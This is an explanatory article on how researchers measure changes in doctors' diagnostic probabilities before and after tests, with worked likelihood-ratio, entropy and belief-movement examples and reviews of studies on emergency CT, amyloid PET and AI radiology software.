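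*Likelihood Ratios* (2013), a teaching sheet from the University of Western States, gives students the rule of thumb that a likelihood ratio of 0.5 lowers the probability of disease by about 15 percentage points, a ratio of 0.2 by about 30, and a ratio of 0.1 by about 45. According to the sheet, these figures work best near 50% and fail towards either end of the scale. For a patient with a 10% chance of disease, a ratio of 0.1 lowers the probability to about 1%, a fall of only about 9 points.

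The Spanish trial of the gaxilose test used the absolute difference. Monsalve-Hernando and colleagues decided that the gaxilose test would pass if its average change was no more than 10 points below that of the breath test. Its average change was 7.5 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower limit was 1.55 points higher, so it passed. Readers can judge a limit of 10 points without understanding odds. But a larger average change in points can mean either that doctors took the test to be stronger evidence or that their initial estimates had more room to change. Random assignment makes the second explanation less likely in this trial, but that explanation could account for the whole difference in a study that compares two tests without randomising.

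OTA's *Four Common X-Ray Procedures* (1982), a report from the office that then advised the US Congress on technology, questioned whether researchers should use doctors' probabilities, on the grounds that accuracy studies already provide a likelihood ratio and subjective estimates would add inaccuracy. This is a good objection if the aim is to find out how informative the test is, but not if the aim is to find out how doctors interpret it, since the published ratio would be 9 even if every doctor treated it as 2. Researchers who have both the published ratio and the one implied by doctors' estimates can compare them.

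Implied ratios are usually best averaged as logarithms. The worked case has ratios of 9 for a positive result and 0.11 for a negative one. These are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, yet their plain average is about 4.6, which looks like evidence for the disease. Their base-2 logarithms are +3.2 and −3.2, which average to zero. Each unit is one doubling or halving of the odds. Logarithms also add up over successive results, so a doctor who doubles her odds after each of two scans has moved by 2 units in total.

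### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is, whichever way they lean. For a disease that is either present or absent, the formula is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when the doctor's estimate is 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty, and 0 when the estimate is 0% or 100%. The drop in entropy from the pre-test to the post-test estimate therefore measures how much more certain the doctor has become.

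The reduction in entropy is different from how much she changed her mind. If she goes from 30% to 70%, her entropy is the same as before, although she now thinks the disease is likely rather than unlikely. In the worked case, the positive result moves her almost twice as many percentage points as the negative one, but it reduces her entropy by only 0.15 bits, compared with 0.61, because she started out thinking the patient was probably well and ends at 79%, still fairly unsure. The doctor who goes from 0.3% to 1.5% becomes less certain, so her reduction is negative.

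The average reduction in entropy therefore gives little weight to results that overturn a confident mistake, because those results often leave the doctor in doubt for a while. I would not use it as the only measure.

### Changes in the leading diagnosis

In many studies, doctors give only a leading diagnosis and their confidence in it. *Assessing Diagnostic Confidence* (Ng and Palmer, 2008) compared five ways to analyse such answers by applying each to data from 62 patients with acute abdominal pain. The patients' doctors had given a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 100% before and after a CT scan.

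The simplest measure is a count of changed diagnoses, and there were 27. A count treats a doctor who moves from 51% for kidney stones to 51% for appendicitis the same as one who moves from 95% to 95%. It also records nothing for the 35 patients whose diagnosis stayed the same, even where the doctor became far more confident. The five methods all use the confidence figures instead:

- The basic method subtracts the first confidence from the second, even when they refer to different diseases.
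- The retained-diagnosis method does the same subtraction but leaves out patients whose diagnosis changed.
- The Omary method, named after the first author of a 1996 study of ankle X-rays, adjusts the first figure when the diagnosis changes. A doctor who was 70% confident in the old diagnosis had at most 30% left for the new one, so the method subtracts 30% instead of 70%.
- The method of Tsushima, Aoki and Endo (2003) uses the final diagnosis as well. Confidence counts as positive if the doctor's diagnosis was right and negative if it was wrong.
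- The score-based method, which Ng and Palmer had devised themselves, also takes account of how serious each mistake is.

Two of Ng and Palmer's invented patients, both with appendicitis, show how much the methods' results can differ. The first patient's doctor was already correct before the scan.

| Method | Appendicitis at 70%, then renal colic at 90% | Renal colic at 70%, then an ovarian cyst at 50% |
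|---|---|---|
| Basic | +20 | −20 |
| Retained diagnosis | Left out | Left out |
| Omary | +60 | +20 |
| Tsushima | −160 | +20 |
| Score-based | −3.83 | −2.83 |

After the scan, the first patient's doctor switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one and became more confident. The basic method scores this as a benefit, and the Omary method scores it as a larger one. Ng (2003) had made the same criticism in a conference abstract also titled *Assessing Diagnostic Confidence*, subtitled "Being Confidently Wrong Can Be Dangerous for Health". Tsushima's method scores the correct diagnosis +70 and the wrong one −90, a change of −160, which reflects what happened to the patient much better.

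The Omary figure is still a reasonable measure of how far the doctor's belief moved. Her confidence in renal colic had been 30% at most, so it must have risen by at least 60 points, though the figure doesn't show whether it should have risen.

Tsushima's method also has problems. It treats all wrong diagnoses alike, so the second doctor gains 20 points for being less confident in an ovarian cyst than she was in renal colic, although she has still missed the appendicitis. The score also jumps when the leading diagnosis changes. If a patient with appendicitis could only have that or renal colic, a doctor who raises her probability of appendicitis from 49% to 51% goes from −51 to +51, a gain of 102 points for a 2-point change in belief. Finally, the method rewards overconfidence. A doctor who is right in 70% of such cases and always states a confidence of c will average 0.7c − 0.3c = 0.4c, so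 she scores best by claiming to be 100% sure.

The score-based method deals with the first of these problems, but someone has to decide how much worse one mistake is than another. Wrongly confirming renal colic in a patient with appendicitis scores −1.17, while wrongly confirming appendicitis in a patient with renal colic scores −0.33. It is sensible to penalise the first mistake more, because untreated appendicitis is usually more dangerous, but the exact figures are a matter of judgement and another hospital could choose different ones.

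With the 62 real patients, average confidence rose from 50.7% to 73.2%. The basic method gave an average gain of 22.6 points, the retained-diagnosis method 17.7, the Omary method 26.5 and the Tsushima method 37.7. The score-based average was also positive. Every method gave a positive average because the scan helped a great deal, reducing the number of patients with a wrong diagnosis from 32 to 12. If a scan had a smaller effect, whether a study appeared to find one could depend on the method used.

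Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by asking for the probability of one named disease both times.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

A probability of 0% means odds of zero, and 100% means infinite odds. A doctor who goes from 0% to 10% therefore has an infinite implied likelihood ratio, and one who stays at 0% has a ratio of 0/0, which is undefined. A single infinite ratio makes the study's average infinite. Changes in percentage points or entropy are always finite. For example, going from 0% to 10% is a change of 10 points.

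Researchers commonly replace 0% with a small number, but the result depends heavily on which number they choose. A rise to 10% gives a ratio of about 22 if they replace 0% with 0.5%, and 111 if they replace it with 0.1%. They can't tell from the doctor's answer which replacement is right. They could report how many respondents gave extreme answers, calculate the result with two different replacements, and use the median ratio, which a few infinite values will not affect.

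Rounding causes a similar problem just above zero. If a doctor goes from 1% to 2% on a scale of whole percentages, the ratio appears to be about 2. But her real opinions could have been 1.4% and 1.6%, or 0.6% and 2.4%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 5. Letting respondents answer with decimals or in the form "1 in 5,000" works better for rare events.

### Why a group median can stay still

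Studies with many respondents often report the median estimate before and after. Here are five doctors who read the same ambiguous scan report:

| Doctor | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | +25 |
| B | 20% | 5% | −15 |
| C | 30% | 60% | +30 |
| D | 40% | 20% | −20 |
| E | 60% | 80% | +20 |
| Median | 30% | 30% | +20 |

The median estimate is 30% both before and after the scan, even though every doctor's estimate changed by at least 15 points and three of the five rose. The median depends only on the middle estimate, which was doctor C's before the scan and doctor A's afterwards. The median of the individual changes, by contrast, is +20 points.

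A median can also stay the same because most people didn't change their estimates. Researchers can tell the two situations apart only if they linked each person's answers. They should report the individual changes, or at least how many people raised, lowered or kept their estimates. Individual changes also include random error, so researchers should compare them with changes in the comparison group described earlier, whose members answer twice without seeing a result.

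### Why the average change should be close to zero

In the worked case, the doctor's estimate after the test equals, on average, her estimate before it. A short proof shows that the same holds for every test, provided that the doctor is coherent, meaning that her estimates obey the rules of probability.

Before the result arrives, she can list the possible results r, the probability of each, and the estimate she would hold after it. Her expected post-test estimate is the sum, over all possible results, of

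P(r) × P(disease | r)

P(disease | r) is defined as P(disease and r) / P(r), so multiplying it by P(r) gives P(disease and r), the probability that the patient has the disease and gets result r. Every patient gets exactly one result, so summing these probabilities over all results gives P(disease), the pre-test estimate. A coherent person therefore can't expect a test to raise her estimate on average, since that expectation would be a reason to raise it before the test.

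In the worked case, 34% of results are positive and raise her estimate by 49.4 points. The other 66% lower it by 25.5 points. Each group contributes 16.8 points to the average, in opposite directions, so the average signed change is zero. The average *absolute* change is 16.8 + 16.8 = 33.6, or about 34 points. (The match with the 34% of positive results is a coincidence.) For a coin toss, both averages would be zero. An average signed change near zero is therefore not evidence that a test is useless.

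The average in this proof is over the possible results, not over people. If a hundred doctors see the same positive scan of the same patient, nearly all of them should raise their estimates, and their average change should be well above zero. This distinction matters whenever a study has many respondents and only one result.

The proof also uses the doctor's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose she gives every patient a 30% chance of having the disease before the test, but only 10% have it. Then 18% of patients will test positive, not the 34% her estimate implies, and her average estimate will fall from 30% to 18%. She has updated correctly on each result, so the 12-point fall shows that her starting estimate was too high.

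### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The same reasoning lets researchers check whether people change their minds by too much or too little, without knowing how strong the evidence was. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, two economists, compare two quantities:

- movement: (q − p)²
- reduction in uncertainty: p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)

The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty much as entropy does, with a peak of 0.25 at 50% and a value of zero at 0% and 100%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected movement in a coherent person's beliefs equals her expected reduction in uncertainty, so if she keeps changing her mind, she should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

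The first quantity minus the second simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). The factor 2p − 1 is fixed before the result arrives, and p − q has an expected value of zero because the expected post-test estimate equals the pre-test estimate. Their product therefore also has an expected value of zero.

In the worked case, the average movement is

0.34 × 0.494² + 0.66 × 0.255² ≈ 0.126

The doctor's uncertainty starts at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. It falls to 0.163 after a positive result and 0.043 after a negative one, an average of 0.084 when weighted by the probability of each result. The average reduction is 0.21 − 0.084, which is also 0.126. The test therefore removes about 60% of her uncertainty on average, and learning the true diagnosis for certain would remove the rest.

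In their 2019 working paper, an earlier version of the article, Augenblick and Rabin also use squared changes, but they mention the Kullback–Leibler divergence as an alternative measure of movement that goes with entropy. For two outcomes it is q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. In the worked case it is 0.75 bits after a positive result and 0.30 bits after a negative one. The average is 0.46 bits, the same as the average reduction in entropy. Unlike the reduction in entropy, this measure is above zero whenever the doctor changes her estimate, including when she moves from 30% to 70%.

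Augenblick and Rabin link departures from equality to four familiar errors. People who overreact to a result, or who neglect the base rate (how common the disease was before the test), change their beliefs more than their gain in certainty justifies. People who underreact, or who give too much weight to what they already believed, change them less. The table shows doctors making each error with the patients from the worked case, 30% of whom have the disease.

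| What the doctor does | After a positive result | After a negative result | Average movement | Average reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct ratio of 9 | 79% | 4.5% | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| Overreacts, as if the ratio were 99 | 98% | 0.4% | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| Underreacts, as if the ratio were 3 | 56% | 12.5% | 0.044 | 0.054 |
| Neglects the base rate, as if starting from 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.149 | 0.120 |
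| Counts the starting odds twice | 62% | 2% | 0.087 | 0.117 |

The gaps are in the predicted directions, but they can be small. The doctor who overreacts exaggerates the evidence elevenfold, yet her movement exceeds her reduction in uncertainty by only 7%. She would have to see nearly 700 such patients for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their test only when total movement is at least 3, which a doctor in the worked case would reach after about 24 patients. The statistical approximation is reasonable with that many patients, but a study of that size would still miss most errors like hers.

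The test also can't detect any error by someone who starts at 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Movement equals the reduction in uncertainty whatever she does next, even if she goes to 100% every time. In effect, the test measures a tendency to drift back towards 50% or away from it.

Random error makes movement look excessive. If each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example of a doctor whose opinion never changes, movement rises by 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 on average, ignoring the limits of the scale. The average reduction in uncertainty stays the same. A doctor who interprets every result perfectly would then show average movement of 0.146 against an average reduction in uncertainty of 0.126, an excess of 16%. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that large random errors may be a fault worth detecting rather than noise to remove. In a study of one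 test, though, it matters a great deal whether doctors misjudged the result or just marked the scale carelessly.

The two economists tried the test on more than 3,000 forecasters, who had given probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' movement exceeded their reduction in uncertainty by 20%. Those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others, so moving too much seems to be a lasting habit. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the two measures were nearly equal once the economists had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

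Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A study that pooled a weak test with a strong one might therefore find movement and uncertainty in balance even though doctors had misjudged both tests. Researchers should use published likelihood ratios to separate weak tests from strong ones and analyse each group on its own.

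The method requires respondents to give probabilities. If they instead give their best guess of a quantity, such as how many months a patient will live, researchers can't tell from the guesses alone whether they changed too much. Changing a guess from 1 month to 99 and back would be bizarre for one illness but reasonable for another. Researchers would also need to know how uncertain each guess was.

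### When an estimate does not change

A doctor who gives the same estimate before and after a scan may have learned that the scan is uninformative. Its likelihood ratio could be close to 1 for everybody, or only for doctors who have already examined the patient. In either case, both positive and negative results should leave her estimate unchanged. Researchers who have seen only her response to negative results can't yet conclude that this is why her estimate stayed the same.

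She may instead have expected the result. Suppose she starts at 30% and is 97% sure that the scan will be negative. Her estimates after each result, weighted by how likely she thinks that result is, have to average 30%, so a negative scan can't coherently take her below 28% or above 31%. A positive scan, though unlikely, might still change her mind a lot. Researchers can check for this by asking her beforehand how likely each result is. A value-of-information calculation, made before the scan, would include the result she didn't get.

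Odds can also help show changes in small probabilities. In the worked case, a doctor who starts at 1% and sees a negative result should go to 0.1%, a ninefold fall in her odds, but on a scale with steps of 5 points she might mark 0% both times. OTA pointed out that even if more than half of a hospital's X-rays hardly changed doctors' estimates, they would not necessarily be a waste. Doctors often order a test to rule out something rare and dangerous, and most of those tests will confirm what they already thought.

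Another possibility is that she already knew the result. A radiologist may have phoned her before the written report arrived, in which case her pre-test estimate already reflects the scan. The scan may have changed her mind a great deal before researchers asked her anything. Researchers should ask what she has already heard and, if possible, get her estimate before the scan.

Finally, she may have ignored the result, either because she didn't read the report or because she didn't believe it. Her implied likelihood ratio would then be 1, as it would be for an uninformative test. Asking her what the result was and how much she trusts it would separate these cases. If she can't say what the scan found, her unchanged estimate isn't evidence about the scan's value.

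## What before-and-after studies of clinicians have found

Thornbury, Fryback and Edwards piloted their method of measuring changes in doctors' probability estimates at the University of Michigan between 1971 and 1973, according to *Efficacy of diagnostic X-ray examination*. In 1975 they published a study that used likelihood ratios to measure the usefulness of the excretory urogram, a set of X-rays for which staff inject a dye that the kidneys pass into the urine. According to a 1978 letter, Fineberg and colleagues, who had just published a study of brain CT, were using ideas that the Michigan team had developed.

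Later researchers have mostly emphasized simpler results, such as the share of patients whose diagnosis changed. Several have studied CT in emergency departments. This setting suits the before-and-after method because the result usually arrives within hours, so the doctor has little time to learn anything else.

### CT for suspected kidney stones

Abramson and colleagues (2000), in *Impact in the emergency department of unenhanced CT on diagnostic confidence*, surveyed the doctors of 93 patients with suspected renal colic, which is pain from a stone in the urinary tract. They asked the doctors before and after the CT scan how certain they were that the patient had stones and what treatment they planned. The study is small, but its results are easier to interpret than most because the doctors answered about the same disease both times.

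Before the scan, the doctors most often put the chance of stones at 71–90% (35 patients) or 41–60% (30 patients). Afterwards, they put it at 91% or more for 51 patients and at 10% or less for 25. The estimates changed by an average of 34 points, almost certainly measured regardless of direction, since so many ended near zero. A doctor who went from 50% to 91% multiplied the odds of stones by about 10, while one who went from 80% to 91% multiplied them by 2.5.

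Some doctors seem to have still thought stones were a real possibility after a scan showed none. Of the patients whose scans showed no stones, 20 had normal scans and 17 had some other diagnosis, but only 25 estimates of the probability of stones ended at 10% or below. If the doctors gave an estimate for every patient, at least 12 of these 37 patients had a final estimate above 10%. This could be sensible, because a stone may pass before the patient is scanned.

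The treatment plan changed for 57 patients (61%). Doctors wanted an initial urology consultation for 24 patients before the scan and for one afterwards. They had planned to admit 11 patients and apparently admitted six of them. They also admitted seven patients they would otherwise have sent home, so total admissions probably rose from 11 to 13.

### Diagnosis, certainty and plan

A later study at four American centres covered a wider range of complaints. Between July 2012 and January 2014, 245 emergency physicians completed surveys before and after CT for 1,280 patients. They gave a leading diagnosis, their confidence in it from 0% to 100%, an alternative diagnosis they wanted to rule out, and their plans for the patient.

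| Reason for the scan | Patients | Leading diagnosis changed | Median rise in confidence | Admission decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 460 | 51% | 25 points | 25% |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 387 | 42% | 20 points | 19% |
| Headache | 433 | 24% | 13 points | 19% |

A doctor can change her diagnosis, her certainty or her plan without changing the other two, although people often quote figures like these together as evidence that a scan "changed management" or "increased confidence". She may switch her diagnosis from gallstones to appendicitis and be no surer than before. She may become much surer of the appendicitis she already suspected. Or she may keep a patient in hospital overnight because the scan has raised the chance of something serious from 2% to 10%, even though her leading diagnosis and her confidence in it have barely changed.

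In the abdominal pain group, the diagnosis changed for 235 patients and the admission decision for 116. At least 119 patients, about a quarter of the group, therefore got a new diagnosis without a change in the admission decision. The true number could be higher, because some of the 116 may have kept their original diagnosis. Diagnoses changed less than half as often for headache patients as for abdominal pain patients, but admission decisions changed almost as often. The share of changed diagnoses was therefore a poor guide to how much each group's care changed.

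The confidence figures include patients whose leading diagnosis changed between the two answers, so a median rise of 25 points doesn't measure how much surer doctors became of what they already believed.

Doctors who were less confident before the scan were more likely to change their diagnosis, as they should have been. Median confidence after the scan was 95% for all three complaints, so confidence rose less in the headache group mostly because its doctors were more confident to begin with.

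The physicians' alternative diagnoses may have mattered as much as their leading ones. CT helped to confirm or exclude at least 95% of them. If a doctor thinks a headache is probably migraine but orders a scan to exclude a bleed, a normal result might lower the chance of a bleed from 3% to nearly zero. Migraine would still be her leading diagnosis, and her confidence in it might rise only from 90% to 93%. A study that recorded only the leading diagnosis would find that the scan had hardly any effect, even though it let her exclude a bleed.

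Some researchers use scales that make certainty hard to compare across studies. In *Impact of Abdominal CT on the Management of Patients*, physicians treating emergency patients with acute abdominal pain rated their certainty on a five-point scale, and the average rose by 1.5 points after CT. That is a large increase on such a short scale, but nobody can convert it into a change in probability without knowing what each physician meant by a 3 or a 4.

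### What counts as a different plan

Abujudeh and colleagues (2011) also studied emergency patients before and after CT. Their patients had conditions such as kidney stones, appendicitis and bowel obstruction. Doctors changed their plan for 42% of them, and planned admissions fell by 17.5% overall. According to Cardiovascular Business, a trade publication, doctors had planned to admit 440 patients but sent 24.1% of them (about 106) home after the scan. They had planned to discharge 142 but admitted 20.4% of them (about 29). Admissions therefore fell by about 77, but the decision to admit or discharge changed for about 135 patients.

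The 135 are 23% of the 582 patients with either plan, a much lower share than 42%, presumably because the larger figure includes other changes to a patient's care. The same gap appears in other studies of emergency CT:

| Study | Any change in plan | Changed between admission and discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Abramson and colleagues | 61% | About 13% |
| *Impact of Abdominal CT on the Management of Patients* | 60% | At least 18% |
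| Abujudeh and colleagues | 42% | 23% |

The right-hand column comes from the published counts of patients. For the study in the middle row, those counts show only that admission was planned for 42 of the 55 patients and that 32 were admitted. The plan must have changed for at least ten patients, and for more than ten if any patients were admitted who were not originally going to be.

The more parts of a plan researchers count, the more often they will find that at least one has changed. Calling off a urology consultation and calling off an operation both count as one changed plan. To compare two scans, readers therefore need to know what each team counted. Otherwise, they might conclude that CT matters more for kidney stones than for abdominal pain in general, when the admission figures in the table suggest the opposite.

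These findings don't show how many plans would have changed without a scan. Barnes (2011), in *CT alters management cuts hospital admissions in the ED*, reports that Abujudeh and colleagues considered the lack of a control group their study's main limitation. They also had no information on patients whose doctors didn't order CT, and some of those doctors may have been confident enough without it.

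### The treatment threshold

Zwank and colleagues (2014), in *Does computed tomographic scan affect diagnosis and management of patients*, also studied 93 patients with suspected renal colic. Before the scan, all the clinicians thought renal colic was the most likely diagnosis, and all expected to send the patient home. Afterwards, 31 patients (33%) had a different final diagnosis, but only seven (8%) had a change in disposition, which means whether they went home or stayed in hospital. (The clinicians completed the first survey before any test results, so blood and urine tests may explain some of the new diagnoses.)

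Most of the new diagnoses were muscle or joint pain, or back and abdominal pain with no specific cause. Patients with muscle pain or a small kidney stone can usually go home with painkillers. The doctor may therefore have been quite wrong about the cause of the pain, and learned a lot from the scan, but had no reason to change the patient's care.

The treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating, explains this. The formula given earlier for the threshold follows from comparing the expected benefit with the expected harm. If p is the probability of disease, the doctor should treat when

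p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × benefit gives the same rule in odds:

p / (1 − p) > harm / benefit

A large change in a doctor's estimate won't change her decision if both estimates are on the same side of the threshold for acting. Suppose she will give a patient with flank pain painkillers and discharge him if the chance of a kidney stone is above 40%. A scan that raises her estimate from 50% to 95% doesn't change what she does. A much smaller change can alter her decision if it crosses a threshold. Flank pain occasionally comes from a ruptured aortic aneurysm, which kills quickly. If calling a surgeon helps a patient with an aneurysm 49 times as much as it harms one without, the threshold for calling is a 2% chance of an aneurysm, so a change from 1% to 3% is enough to make her call.

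Likelihood ratios multiply the odds, so we can also work out in advance whether a test could change a decision. In the worked case, the test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 9 and a negative result divides them by 9. The test can take a doctor across the threshold only if her pre-test odds are between one-ninth and nine times the threshold odds.

| Treatment threshold | Pre-test estimates at which the test could change the decision |
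|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5% to 27% |
| 50% | 10% to 90% |
| 80% | 31% to 97% |

The doctor in the worked case starts with a probability of 30%. If her threshold for treating is 50%, the test result determines whether she treats. If the threshold is 4%, she treats whatever the result. If it is 80%, she never treats, although a positive result brings her within a percentage point of the threshold. Her beliefs change by the same amount in all three cases, but a researcher who counted only changed plans would call the test decisive in the first case and useless in the other two.

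It also matters which probability the researchers ask about. In the study by Zwank and colleagues, CT found a stone in the ureter or bladder, or one otherwise likely to be causing the pain, in 50 patients. Most of these stones were under 5 mm, and nearly all stones that small pass on their own. Seven were 5 mm or larger. Clinicians called in a urologist for four of those seven patients and admitted three. They had already expected to find stones, so the size of the stone probably changed their plans. If researchers had asked only for the probability of a stone, they might have seen an estimate rise from 90% to 99%, which would not explain why the patient was admitted.

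Clinicians can sometimes tell beforehand that a scan won't affect what they do. Zwank's team asked clinicians to predict whether CT would change their management. They said it would for 30 patients, might for 47, and would not for 16. CT changed management for none of those 16, even though ten turned out to have stones that were causing symptoms. The clinicians often said they had ordered these scans because the patient kept coming back to the emergency department or a senior doctor had asked for one.

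Sixteen correct predictions are encouraging but don't prove much. If the scan changed the plan for one in six such patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no changes in 16. The clinicians also made both the prediction and the later decision, and someone who has just written that a scan won't change the plan may be reluctant to change it. They were less accurate when they thought the scan would or might matter. Of those 77 patients, 13 saw a urologist and seven had a change in disposition, so at most 20 had either.

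### Amyloid scans in memory clinics

The largest before-and-after studies are of amyloid PET, a scan for the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease. IDEAS, an American study whose main results appeared in 2019, recruited patients through 946 dementia specialists at 595 practices, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Amyloid PET Positivity*. The patients were aged 65 or over, were on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a milder loss of memory or thinking. Their specialists were still uncertain of the cause after a full evaluation and expected the scan to affect diagnosis and treatment. *Clinical Impact of Amyloid PET in Diverse Medicare Beneficiaries with Cognitive Impairment* reports that the management plan changed for more than 60% of patients.

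A successor study, New IDEAS, recruited more Black and Latino patients and included people with the typical memory symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, whom the original had left out. *Amyloid PET and clinical management in a diverse, cognitively impaired population*, published in 2025, gives results for 5,757 patients with a median age of 75. Specialists recorded a diagnosis and a plan before the scan, and the researchers compared these with the patient's diagnosis and management about 90 days after it. A change in Alzheimer's drugs, other drugs or counselling counted as a change in management. The researchers had set out to detect a change in at least 30% of patients, and they found that management changed in 59.0% (95% confidence interval 57.6% to 60.5%).

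With a sample this large, chance could explain only a point or two of that figure. The scan's contribution is harder to estimate. Before the scan, specialists wrote down what they intended to do if they had no access to amyloid PET. Afterwards, the researchers recorded what the specialists had done. A doctor may have intended to prescribe a drug that the patient then refused, or may have started counselling because the patient got worse. Either would look like a change in management but could happen without a scan. New IDEAS had no unscanned group to show how common such changes were.

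The results for different kinds of patients are surprising:

| Symptoms | Mild cognitive impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of Alzheimer's disease | 64.8% | 60.9% |
| Atypical | 45.5% | 53.6% |

This result is surprising because doctors are presumably less sure what is wrong with atypical patients, so their estimates could change more. The treatment threshold may explain it. Some newer Alzheimer's drugs are meant only for patients with confirmed amyloid deposits, so a specialist who is already 80% sure may still have to wait for a positive scan before prescribing one. A scan that raises the estimate from 80% to 97% would then change the treatment. For an atypical patient, a fall from 50% to 20% might rule out Alzheimer's disease without suggesting anything else to treat. This explanation is a guess that the published percentages alone can't confirm.

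Other studies of amyloid PET suggest that plans change at least as often as diagnoses. *Quantification of amyloid PET for future clinical use*, a review, reports changes in the diagnosed cause in about 25–31% of cases and changes in management in about 37–72%. The ranges come from partly different studies, so the gap between them is only approximate. But if doctors changed their plans only when they changed the diagnosis, we would expect changes in management to be no more common than changes in diagnosis. Some of the extra changes in plan probably occurred because doctors became more certain of the same diagnosis, and others because studies defined a changed plan broadly.

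Altomare and colleagues had a control group, so the 33-point difference between their early-scan and waiting patients is a better estimate of the scan's own effect on diagnosis. The 59% in New IDEAS can't be adjusted in this way because that study had no control group.

### Software that helps to read scans

Companies now sell AI software that marks possible fractures, tumours or bleeds on medical images. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 such products on the European market and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. Only 18 had evidence at level 3 (effect on diagnostic thinking) or above in Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy.

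A 2025 update, also titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, covers 173 products and papers published up to March 2023. By then 66% of the products had some peer-reviewed evidence, and 31% had evidence at level 3 or above. But the newer papers were no more likely to reach those levels: about 24% did, compared with 22% of the papers in the first review. (The first review gives 27% because it counts 64 of its 237 papers at these levels, while the update counts 53 of the same papers.) So evidence per product increased mainly because researchers had published more papers, most of which were still about accuracy.

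These totals combine levels 3 to 6, so they don't show how many papers assessed diagnostic thinking. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, counted the papers at each level for 16 products that analyse lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Of 60 papers published by January 2025, 42 assessed accuracy, 15 assessed diagnostic thinking, one assessed changes in patient management, and none assessed patients' health or costs to society. By contrast, *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* places most of the evidence on 21 products at level 3, though only seven had independent peer-reviewed publications.

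Level 3 also has a broader meaning in these reviews than in the studies of CT and amyloid PET. Van Leeuwen and colleagues included any comparison of radiologists' performance with and without the software, as well as changes in their judgement. If a radiologist finds 80 of 100 fractures unaided and 90 with the software, the software must have changed some of her answers. But the number of fractures she found doesn't measure how sure she was of each one, or how much the software changed her confidence. Nor does it measure the effect on the emergency doctor who reads her report and decides what to do with the patient. None of these reviews reports how many papers had researchers ask for a probability before and after the software's output, but the number is probably much smaller than the number placed at level 3.

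Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that evidence of accuracy may be enough when software only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, and that requiring more evidence could only raise the software's price. The argument is weaker for software that flags a possible disease, because the software's value depends on whether the doctor believes the flag.

Some researchers have also begun to ask clinicians about their plans. In April 2026, 231 emergency physicians completed an online survey about 20 simulated cases of possible pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). For each case, they said whether they would order a chest CT, then answered again with AI help. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that they wanted CT in 8.1% of cases before the AI helped, and describes the AI's effect as redirecting CT use rather than reducing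 it. The total number of scans ordered is therefore a poor guide to how many physicians changed their plans. Similarly, admissions in Abujudeh's study fell by 77, but the destination changed for 135 patients.

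## Whether beliefs move by the right amount

When a scan raises a doctor's estimate by 49 points, she may have interpreted it correctly or read far too much into it. Most studies of CT and amyloid PET can't show which, because the researchers didn't compare the doctors' estimates with what they should have been.

A doctor's post-test estimate can be wrong because she started from the wrong pre-test estimate, misjudged the strength of the result, or both. Suppose she ends at 95% in the worked case, where the right answer is 79%. She could have started at 68% instead of 30% and then used the correct likelihood ratio of 9. Or she could have started correctly at 30% and treated the result as if its ratio were 44. In the first case she needs to learn how common the disease is among patients like this one, and in the second, how much the result should change her estimate. Researchers who have both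 of her estimates can tell these errors apart by comparing her implied likelihood ratio (her post-test odds divided by her pre-test odds) with the published one.

### What 553 practitioners got wrong

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care. For each of four written cases, respondents gave the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The researchers compared these estimates with the correct answers, which a panel of physicians worked out from published research.

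The table gives the median answers for five results, with the panel's figures in brackets. The last column shows the estimates respondents would have reached by applying the published ratio to their own starting estimates.

| Result | Before | After | Implied ratio | Published ratio | After, with the published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive stress test (heart disease) | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 21.0 | 2.0–2.7 | 18–23% |
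| Positive urine culture (urinary infection) | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 69% |
| Negative mammogram (breast cancer) | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 5% (under 0.05%) | 1.0 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.3–1.2% |
| Positive mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 44.3 | 13–33 | 41–63% |
| Positive chest X-ray (pneumonia) | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 4.8 | 2.6 | 91% |

The stress test is the clearest case of respondents misjudging the strength of a result. The patient was a 43-year-old woman with unusual chest pain and no risk factors. Respondents put her probability of disease at 10% before the test, which was too high, and at 70% after a positive result. The published likelihood ratio would have raised their 10% only to about 20%. Moving from 10% to 70% implies a ratio of 21, which would have raised even the correct starting probability to between 18% and 49%.

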